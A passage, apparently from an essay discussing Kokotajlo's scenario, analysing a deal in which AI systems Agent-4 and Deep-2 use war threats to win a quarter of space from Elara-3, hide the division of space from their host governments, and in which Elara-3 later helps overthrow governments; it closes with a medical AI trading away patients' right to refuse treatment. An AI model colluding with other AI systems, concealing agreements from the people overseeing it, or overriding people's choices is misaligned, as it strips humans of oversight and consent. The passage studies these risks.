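A quarter of space may also have been a bad deal for Elara-3's side. Shortly before the agreement, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at only 10%. If refusing would have given Elara-3's side a 90% chance of getting everything, accepting a quarter made sense only if a quarter was worth at least 90% as much as the whole, or if a war would have done terrible damage. Elara-3 accepted partly because it cared about the deaths a war would cause, which gave the other AIs' threats more force. Kokotajlo comments that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything.

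People also don't all share in Elara-3's quarter on equal terms. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell the governments that host them about the arms control treaty but not about the division of space. Those governments accept Consensus-1 because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is and they have few alternatives to war. Elara-3 later helps to overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes. Even in the United States, only the highest levels of government know about the full deal.

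A patient in one of the hospitals could be in a similar position. The medical lineage might bargain hard for cures, which the patient wants, but trade away the patient's right to refuse treatment, which nobody trained it to value.
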